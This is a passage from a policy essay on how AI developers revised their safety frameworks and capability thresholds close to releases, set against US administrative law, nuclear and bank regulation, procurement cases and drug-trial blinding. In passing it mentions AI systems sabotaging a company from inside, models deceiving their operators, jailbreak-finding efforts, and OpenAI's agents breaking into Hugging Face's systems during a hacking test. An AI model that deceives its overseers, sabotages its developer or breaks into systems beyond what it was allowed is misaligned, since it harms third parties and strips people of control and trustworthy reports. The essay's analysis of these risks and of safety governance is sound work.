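The second revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, and narrowed the security requirement. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) committed Anthropic to dealing with most insider threats and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 covered only "basic" insider risk and excluded all sophisticated insiders. The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it is defined by access rather than skill. It applies to anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard could therefore exclude threats from an ordinary engineer.

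Anthropic gave two reasons. The weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and only a few employees could steal the weights. For AI research, the main worry is that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker. Having few potential thieves makes theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm a theft would do. If even one employee copied the weights and posted them online, anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy without safeguards.

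According to Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, some people thought ASL-3 was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from taking the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If he is right, a strict reading of version 2.1 might have forced Anthropic to delay Opus 4 or break its own rules by releasing it. That would make the change understandable, but Anthropic gave a different reason in the changelog.

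The timing gives outsiders reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the change was biased, because the dates don't reveal which of Opus 4's results the people who approved the change had seen. The procedure does little to settle the matter. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and they also propose changes to the policy. The board must approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and Anthropic publishes them before they take effect. This is more open than what the payroll panel did, but in both cases the people who did the scoring could also propose new rules.

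The framework worked in one important respect. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. That decision is evidence against critics' claim that these frameworks never constrain anybody.

### Version 3.0 drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, the company had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that this wording implied Anthropic would pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up, and that Version 3.0 removed the wording.

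Anthropic also divided its safeguards into those it would provide regardless of what its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. The first group included its existing ASL-3 protections. Anthropic moved protection against theft by a state into the second group. It had previously started from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it, but now it started from a lower standard and would go further if rivals did or if it had a clear lead.

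In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". The reports would cover some models it used only internally and explain why it had decided to go ahead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards where it could do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The situation would have let the company use its escape clause, but the company changed the policy beforehand because it expected the situation to arise.

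Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change since February 2025, gave a reason that matters more for late revisions in general. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds, because under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one could have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally. He didn't think the company had actually made an unreasonable call, but in the Magnox case, the judge found that evaluators under similar pressure had fudged their scores.

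Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he also saw no way to secure the weights against a determined state by then without halting development, perhaps for years. He thought the tests couldn't give a clear result either. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk from its models was high, and it couldn't show that the risk was low. He expected governments to think a company alarmist if it paused with so little evidence to show them.

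Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the pledge and honour it, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and say why. They thought the third option was the most honest, since they had never expected the company to pause. But they listed several drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible warning that the risks were serious, whereas a paragraph in a report is not. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adding any new reporting. And Anthropic would still set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact, since the policy required independent review only in narrow circumstances.

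In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but objected to the broken promise itself, arguing that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. A follow-up under the same title described the new version as a plan of action that the company could change at any time. Chris Painter of METR worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

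The complaint about reliance is strong. New Haven's firefighters had studied for an exam that the city then discarded, and some people who trusted Anthropic's pledge may have relied on it when deciding, for example, whether to work there. The footnote weakens their claim only a little, because Anthropic knew that many people read the pledge as firm and did little to correct them. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. He thought people should judge a revision on its merits instead of presuming that any loosening is wrong.

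Karnofsky is right that a heavy penalty can tempt a company to misjudge its own model, but the company could keep the penalty and have someone else assess the model. He replied that outside review was still experimental and that few organisations were both qualified and independent, although Anthropic was already trying it. That was a fair objection in February 2026, but it became less persuasive later that year, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pace of research with access to internal data.

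The argument about security fits the revision better. If no company can protect its weights from a determined state in the near future, a promise to do so or stop is in effect a promise to stop. Anthropic could have said that in 2023, when it had much less to lose. By 2026 it expected to reach the thresholds, so its position was like that of a council that lowers a pass mark before bids arrive because it already thinks the incumbent will fall short. The timing wasn't neutral, though it was better than waiting for the scores, and Karnofsky argued that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal.

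In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed version 3 of Anthropic's framework among reasons to doubt the company's seriousness about safety. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied by citing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as filtering biology questions aggressively and delaying a model called Mythos. Such decisions are better evidence of good faith than sincere assurances. But Amodei conceded that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each of them, and they don't show whether the changes in version 3 were right.

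### Two thresholds redefined

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, making nine since 2023. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report.

The company now has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons and resembles the old ASL-3 threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The company dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy in version 3.0, and Williams and Freund found no explanation.

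CB-2 covers novel weapons. In version 2.2, the corresponding threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and speeding up its existing methods could be enough. In version 3.4, the model must be able to do the work of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team with recent PhDs could design and use a new weapon without recruiting one. The harm must be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold describes what people fear more clearly, but it also looks harder to meet. It carries a lighter duty too, since Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 protections at this level but now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, along with policy advice on detecting and responding to such threats.

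The AI research threshold needs some arithmetic. Version 2.2 defined its upper level as two years of normal progress in one. Progress here means growth in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. Because this growth multiplies from year to year, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly figure. Anthropic estimated that training computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training were worth 3-fold:

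4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 a year, so the threshold was 35² ≈ 1,200

Anthropic rounded this to a 1,000-fold increase in one year. The final factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If it had been 2, the yearly figure would have been about 24 and the threshold about 550. Defenders of the revisions say early thresholds depended heavily on guesses, and this one did.

In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced the 2018–2024 average with two comparisons. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. The fastest period can't be slower than the average of the years it comes from, so this change probably makes the threshold harder to reach. It must also be plausible that automating research caused much of the speed-up. But a model can now also reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's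 researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

The burden of proof also changed, which may matter more than the change in the numbers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and if there was doubt, the model counted as having crossed it. Under the definition in version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic determines that it does.

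### The threshold is met

In November 2026 outsiders got an unusually good look at how the new threshold worked, because Anthropic had given METR access to unreleased models' scores and other internal data and had let it interview researchers. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times, so it was unclear whether the rate had doubled. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

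The estimate also depended on which models were included. The steady acceleration was hard to see from public models alone but visible when unreleased models were included. Only the company and its invited reviewers had the unreleased models' scores.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Version 3.4 had taken effect only a week before that mid-July date. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' findings, said that "dramatic acceleration", one of the two ways to meet the AI research threshold, seemed to have begun already.

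Anthropic was allowed to redact METR's work and redacted a lot of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the findings harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

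By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing dated 2 November, it warned investors that it might be approaching the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it should treat the threshold as met (Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second filing as saying that the company based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the second filing, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

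The two documents are consistent, because the definition covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. But under version 2.2, an uncertain assessment would probably not have been enough to keep Mythos 5.2 below the line. The consequences of crossing it had changed even more:

| At the AI research threshold | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| In case of doubt | Treat the model as having crossed | The threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is |
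| Security | At least enough to stop theft by a state | Ambitious research projects towards that level, which is now a recommendation for the industry |
| Argument for safety | Expected to show that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Report on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, with outside review |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Do not train or deploy | No pledge to pause |

In February, Anthropic dropped the requirement for state-proof security at this threshold, and in November it announced that it had reached the threshold. This sequence is the strongest support for the critics' view that the company loosened the requirement before it could take effect. It also supports Karnofsky, who had argued that the company would find it easier to be honest about its models if the consequences were less severe. Under the old policy, it would have had strong reasons to avoid the November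 announcement. The events fit both accounts, so we can't tell from them which motive mattered more.

The company had other reasons to be candid besides the new policy. METR had already published its view, and a company selling shares can face legal claims if it misleads investors. Investors might also welcome news that the company's research was speeding up.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one of its Roadmap goals on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everything outsiders found through the company's bug bounties, which pay people for discovering weaknesses. The report keeps the original February wording beside the result, so readers can see that Anthropic didn't rewrite the goal to fit what it had achieved. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been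 met.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because the company had already given up its pledge, this pause counts against the prediction that flexibility would mean carrying on without pausing. It also weakens the claim that competition prevents any developer from stopping alone. However, the old pledge covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause without breaking a promise.

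### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger: cyber attack, weapons, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own. The second tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and for model behaviour. It moved self-replication, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, to a list of research topics.

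OpenAI must have had most of o3's results when it published the new framework, because it published those results a day later. It rated o3 below the "High" threshold in all three categories. Earlier models had reached "Medium" for persuasion, one level below the point at which the old framework would have blocked a release. Removing persuasion from the framework therefore lifted a constraint that might soon have mattered. Nothing indicates that o3 needed the change to be released. OpenAI also had a respectable reason for it, since persuasion harms people more gradually than a weapon does and is harder to tie to one model's test score.

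Like Anthropic, OpenAI allowed itself to loosen its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. This is stricter than Anthropic's footnote because it limits how far OpenAI can loosen its requirements, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

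Google DeepMind's revisions look less like attempts to favour its own models. In February 2025 it dropped self-replication but added a section on models that deceive their operators, and recommended a security level for each threshold. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company. By then its Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an early warning for cyber attack, meaning that a successor might soon reach the threshold. A company trying to escape its duties could have raised the threshold at that point. However, the February version warned that Google might not follow the framework if other developers didn't adopt something similar.

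### Astra and the missing safeguards

The clearest case of a developer declaring a threshold met at some disadvantage to itself is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber attack. It later placed Astra at that level and restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities.

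OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the definition in between. Since April 2025, "Critical" had included the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI described Astra in very similar terms. It could have argued that the systems weren't well enough defended or that people had helped too much, so its decision is evidence that developers don't always interpret their thresholds in their own favour.

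It is limited evidence, because a company can also gain from calling its model dangerous. In the announcement, OpenAI told customers and investors that Astra was extremely capable, and it still released a restricted version. Being blamed for Hugging Face would also have made a finding of "not Critical" hard to defend. The payroll panel, by contrast, had nobody watching when it decided that 68 was good enough.

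The safeguards are more troubling than the definition. The 2025 framework specified the protections OpenAI needed for "High" models, but for "Critical" ones it said only that OpenAI should halt further development until it had specified them. Once Astra approached the Critical threshold, the company therefore had to stop or write the missing safeguards, and whoever wrote them would know which model they were for. The public dates don't show whether OpenAI settled the safeguards before or after concluding that Astra was Critical.

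Anthropic had left a similar gap when it put off defining most of ASL-4. Both companies had reasons to wait, since in 2025 nobody knew much about protecting a model that didn't exist yet. But leaving the rules for the highest levels blank made a late revision almost certain, however honest the people involved were, and gave outsiders no earlier standard for judging the restrictions on Astra.

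## How do these revisions compare with government practice?

Government rules, as written, are stricter than the developers' on almost every point. For example, OpenAI had to write safeguards for "Critical" models when it already had such a model, and could do so in private. A US regulator that had no rule for a dangerous product would normally have to propose one publicly and invite objections.

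| | US federal agency changing a binding safety rule | AI developer changing its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | The agency, within limits set by Congress | The developer |
| Who scores? | Varies: the agency, or the regulated firm with the agency checking | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Is there advance notice? | Usually, with time for public comment | Only if the developer chooses |
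| Must it publish reasons? | Yes, and a court can review them | Yes, for "material" changes under California law |
| Does a change apply to cases already under test? | Not to past conduct, unless Congress has clearly allowed it | Nothing prevents it |
| Who can challenge it? | Anyone the change harms directly enough to have a right to sue | Public authorities, and only for breaches of specific legal duties |

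### How an American regulator changes a standard

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to change a binding rule publishes its proposal, takes public comments, and explains the final version. The new rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Anyone harmed by it can then ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court set out what an agency must explain when it changes policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word on television, but it reversed that policy in 2004 and then found two awards shows indecent that Fox had aired before the change. The Court upheld the new policy by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old.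 It must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

Developers' revisions would meet that test to varying degrees. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it announced the change and gave reasons. But in 2024 it left its broader escape clause out of the list of notable changes, and an agency has to change position openly. Under the reliance requirement, Anthropic would also have had to say more to people who had trusted its pledge to pause.

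In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. In 1981 the US health department had changed how it calculated hospital wage costs, which reduced what some hospitals could claim for treating elderly patients. A court struck the change down because the department had skipped notice and comment. The department later went through the proper procedure, applied the same rule to the earlier period, and made seven hospitals return more than $2 million. In 2012 the Court applied a similar principle to Fox, setting aside the findings against it because the broadcasters had not had fair notice of the stricter policy when the shows aired.

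These protections would do less for AI safety than they seem to. Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, so the change wasn't retroactive in the *Bowen* sense. The ban on retroactive rules mainly protects regulated companies from new burdens, and companies don't object when a regulator retroactively relaxes a requirement. The 30-day wait also has an exception for rules that relieve a restriction.

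The public benefits more from notice, comment and stated reasons when an agency loosens a rule. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts before it had taken effect. State Farm, a car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had to justify dropping a safety standard and had not done so. For example, the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The case got to court partly because insurers pay for injuries and so had a financial interest in the stricter rule.

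Agencies can also avoid notice and comment by reinterpreting a rule instead of changing it. The US labour department decided in 2006 that mortgage loan officers weren't entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 that they generally were. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the department could reverse itself without inviting comments because the underlying regulation had stayed the same. A regulator can therefore reinterpret a rule quietly, much as the Walloon evaluators read their environmental criterion "flexibly", although a court can still reject the new reading.

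### Limits that moved as the regulated approached them

In June 2011, after a year-long investigation of America's ageing nuclear power stations, the Associated Press reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had repeatedly relaxed safety standards when plants were close to breaching them.

One of these standards concerned the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. Years of radiation make the steel brittle at higher and higher temperatures, so a sudden rush of cold water in an emergency could crack it. Engineers track this with a "reference temperature", which the Commission limits. According to the Associated Press, many plants had exceeded the limit or come near it. The Commission first raised the limit by 50%, and later to 78% above the original.

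The investigation found the same pattern elsewhere. The regulator allowed more leakage after valves leaked, up to 20 times the original limit, and accepted an easier test after steam generator tubes cracked.

The Commission's officials argued that the original limits had been stricter than safety required, so they could reduce the margins without danger. For the reactor vessels, this argument had some support. The Commission first proposed the rule containing the second increase in 2007 and finished it in 2010, after public comment. The rule drew on years of computer modelling of how vessels crack, and a plant could use the higher limit only if it inspected its vessel for flaws and got the Commission's approval.

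So the Commission did nearly everything in the left-hand column of the table, but it still appeared to favour the plants by loosening the limit whenever one was about to exceed it. That appearance doesn't settle whether the engineering was wrong. Engineers who know little about a material sensibly leave a large margin, and a smaller one may be enough once they know more. However, a regulator is likely to pay for research into whether a limit is too strict only when plants are nearing it, since nobody needs the answer while every plant is far below it. Even honest research prompted in this way will mostly find reasons to loosen the limit.

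The Associated Press was looking for relaxed standards, so its list can't show how often the Commission tightened them. In 2012, for instance, the Commission ordered plants to prepare for the kind of disaster that had struck Fukushima, Japan, the year before.

The bank stress tests of 2009 come closer to a late revision. During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much money 19 large banks would lose in a deeper recession and how much extra capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, each would need. They showed the banks preliminary results, and the banks argued back. The Wall Street Journal then reported, partly from unnamed sources, how far the figures had moved:

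| Bank | Preliminary shortfall | Published shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | More than $50 billion | $33.9 billion |
| Citigroup | About $35 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $17.3 billion | $13.7 billion |

The newspaper also reported that the regulators had used a more generous measure of capital than many analysts expected. This is weaker evidence of a late change than the table, because analysts' expectations are not published rules. Some of the reductions were reasonable. Citigroup got credit for already arranged deals that would raise its capital, and ignoring them would have overstated its shortfall. Officials said they had listened to the banks without making the tests less rigorous.

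But only the banks could challenge the preliminary results. Depositors and taxpayers, who would have suffered from a test that was too lenient, didn't know the figures existed. Giving a regulated company a hearing tends to correct errors that hurt the company, much as rescoring only failed bids does.

In December 2024 banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve under administrative law, arguing that it should have put its stress-test models and scenarios out for public comment. In October 2025 the Fed proposed doing so. Public comment would make a late change to the models harder to hide, but banks that know the models in advance could also adjust their business to score well.

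These cases make government practice look less impressive. Legal procedure usually requires a regulator to keep a record and give reasons, but it works best for those who know about a change and can afford to challenge it, usually the companies that want looser limits.

### What the new AI laws require

Until recently, no law set rules for how AI developers revise their safety frameworks. California passed the first American state law to do so, and New York and Illinois have copied much of it. The European Union has a separate code of practice.

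| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| After a revision | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is "material" | Record how and why in a changelog; give the regulator an unredacted copy within five business days | Same as California | Same as California |
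| Outside check on the framework | None required | The EU's AI Office | A new state office, which can add reporting rules | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Set by the EU's AI Act, not the code | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't set or approve those thresholds.

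The 30 days run from the change, so a developer has to explain it afterwards but doesn't have to give advance notice. It could apparently loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that it would have held back under the old threshold, and publish its reasons on 31 March. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, which might alert a careful reader, and it must not make materially misleading statements about whether it is following its framework. But the law does not require it to keep the old threshold for a model it has already tested.

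The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law also doesn't define a "material modification", so it is unclear which changes count. Removing a pledge to pause would surely be one. A developer might not see a new way of counting successful attacks in a cyber test as one, although the earlier scoring examples showed that such choices can change a result by a large factor.

California is more careful than AI developers about changing its threshold. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as the 10²⁶ figure, and it must consider whether developers will be able to tell before they start training that the law applies to them. Developers don't have to give the public similar advance notice when they change their own thresholds.

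The penalty is also small, since one million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the framework duties cover. A developer that broke its own framework to release a profitable model could treat the fine as a minor cost, though a public finding that it had done so might hurt it more.

New York's final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats California's 30-day duty almost word for word. Its main addition is an office in the state's financial services department that can write further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the rules could also make developers report or publish more, such as what they do after a serious incident. The office might be able to use its rules to ask for advance notice of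 a looser threshold without a new act.

Illinois went further and, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, became the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

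Such an auditor could establish whether a developer followed its framework and explained its revisions on time. But the auditor only checks compliance, and a developer that openly lowers a threshold and then meets the lower one has complied. The public auditors in Australia and Ontario had a wider remit, so they could criticise decisions that broke no selection rule. The developer also chooses and pays the Illinois auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

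The European rules specify more of what a framework must contain. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, requires companies that sign to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. At least one level must be above anything the model has reached. Companies must also leave a safety margin and outline the safeguards they would need at each level. A framework that left the safeguards for its top level blank would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

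The code also provides for late revisions. Signatories must reassess their framework at least once a year, and sooner if a model turns out to have materially different abilities that could undermine the framework. Reconsidering the criteria because of the results makes sense here, because a new ability may reveal a danger that the framework missed, though it would alarm a procurement court. Signatories must not go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they judge this by their own criteria, which they can revise.

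Signing the code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it meets the binding rules in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a European fine could be far larger than an American one.

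The explanations also differ in who can read them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports on new models with European disclosures that go directly to regulators. The AI Office can examine passages that a company would black out for the public, but outsiders must trust the office to raise any objections.

### What the White House accord adds

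On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

The accord could bring in outside auditors nationwide more than a year before Illinois requires them, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms also cover how companies supervise themselves, not how they change a threshold, so a company could honour all of them and still revise its framework the week before a release.

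### Has anyone used these duties?

By the end of 2026, only the Californian and European duties were in force. No authority is publicly known to have used either to challenge a revised threshold.

Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause less than two months after California's law took effect. The company published the new text and its reasons straight away, so it would probably have met the law's 30-day duty if it applied. But Williams and Freund mention in a footnote that Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. If the duty covers only that document, the company can rewrite its better-known policy without having to justify the changes to the state.

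The law's wording might not allow such a neat division. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, which describes Anthropic's older policy fairly well. A court would have to decide, and only California's attorney general can bring the case. New York's act explicitly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* found no such right in the Illinois bill, which the governor had not yet signed, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

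### How far does the procurement comparison hold?

Procurement rules depend heavily on losing bidders to enforce them. A runner-up knows the published criteria, has spent money relying on them, and may win damages or another chance at the contract. Energy Solutions had these reasons to go through the Magnox scores line by line, which is how the public learned about the fudged thresholds.

Nobody is in that position when an AI developer loosens a threshold. The general public bears the risk, but most people will never hear of the change and couldn't sue over it. Rival developers understand the change best, but they may welcome it as an excuse to loosen their own thresholds. Employees may come closest. California's law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach to the authorities, but a lawful revision that they merely think unwise may be neither.

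An AI developer also has a different role from the council in the payroll example. The council would have to use a bad system if it chose one, so it had some reason to want an honest score. The developer is more like the payroll firm, if the firm had set the pass mark, scored its own bid and awarded itself the contract. An even closer comparison would be a nuclear operator that could set its own limit for brittle steel in its reactors, which no country would be likely to accept.

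Procurement law also treats late changes alike whether they tighten or loosen the criteria, because its main concern is fairness between bidders. Raising a pass mark after reading the bids is unfair to a firm that met the old one. But a developer that adds safeguards after a worrying test is unfair to nobody, and a rule that delayed those safeguards could be dangerous. The case for adopting procurement's strict rules therefore applies mainly to changes that loosen a safety framework.

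Even then, developers can argue, as the council cannot, that they had little experience to draw on when they set their criteria. Public bodies have bought thousands of payroll systems and can check how often they fail. When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first thresholds, no model had the abilities they described, and nobody knew which tests would detect those abilities or which safeguards would work. Some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong, and a developer that kept to them all would have spent effort on the wrong dangers. This is a good reason to expect more revisions than a procurement court would allow.

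It is a weaker reason to expect looser ones. The nuclear regulator could point to research suggesting that the vessels were safer than the original limit assumed. An AI developer that learns a threat is smaller than it assumed can make the same case, as the developers may have done when they changed their minds about self-replication. But when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it still couldn't show whether the weapons risk from its models was high or low. It argued from what rivals would do and what security was achievable, neither of which makes a model less dangerous.

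## How can criteria be changed without losing legitimacy?

Medical researchers and physicists also discover partway through a study that some of their rules are wrong. A drug company that chose its measure of success after seeing the results could make a useless drug look effective, much as a procurement panel can make its favourite win. Researchers in medicine and physics can revise their rules, but preferably before they see the results.

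### What a drug trial may change

In a typical drug trial, patients are randomly assigned to the new drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which they got. The company states beforehand which outcome will show whether the drug works, such as deaths within a year. After the last measurement, some time passes before anyone "breaks the blind" by matching patients to treatments. The international guideline ICH E9, published in Europe as EMEA's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2006), treats the breaking of the blind as the main dividing line for changes to the criteria.

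Before the blind is broken, the company can still revise much of its analysis. Its statisticians may decide how to handle missing or implausible measurements, or which patients to leave out of some analyses. Suppose one patient's recorded blood pressure is impossibly high. Nobody knows whether deleting the figure would favour the drug or the placebo, so the statisticians have to decide on medical grounds. Changing a main feature of the analysis requires a formal amendment to the protocol, the trial's master plan. The company must also record when it finalised its analysis plan and when it broke the blind.

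Afterwards, researchers may still try other analyses, but only those in the protocol or its amendments can confirm that the drug works. If nobody planned for extreme values, EMEA asks for one analysis that includes them and another that removes or reduces their effect.

Some trials can't hide the results from everyone until the end, because a drug may be saving lives or harming people. A committee of outside experts can look at the results for each treatment while the trial is running. The company and the doctors learn only whether to continue, stop or make a change, so the people who could rewrite the trial's rules don't know the results.

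The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline written by regulators and industry, covers trials that adapt to early results, for example by dropping the weaker of two doses. The protocol must list the possible changes before the trial starts. Even when a change is planned, the risk of a false positive can more than double if a company adjusts the size of a trial according to the drug's early performance and then analyses the data as if the size had been fixed from the start.

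A change can also reveal the results that prompted it. Suppose a trial uses a formula that sets a higher recruitment target the weaker the drug looks. Anyone who knows the formula and the new target can work out how the drug is doing. The FDA suggests allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that each is consistent with a wide range of results.

### Hiding the answer from physicists

In a 2015 article in *Nature*, Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and law professor, and Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis, in which researchers hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. Conley, Goldhaber and colleagues had used this method in *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* to recheck the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Several of them, including Perlmutter, had helped make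 that discovery, so they had an interest in confirming it.

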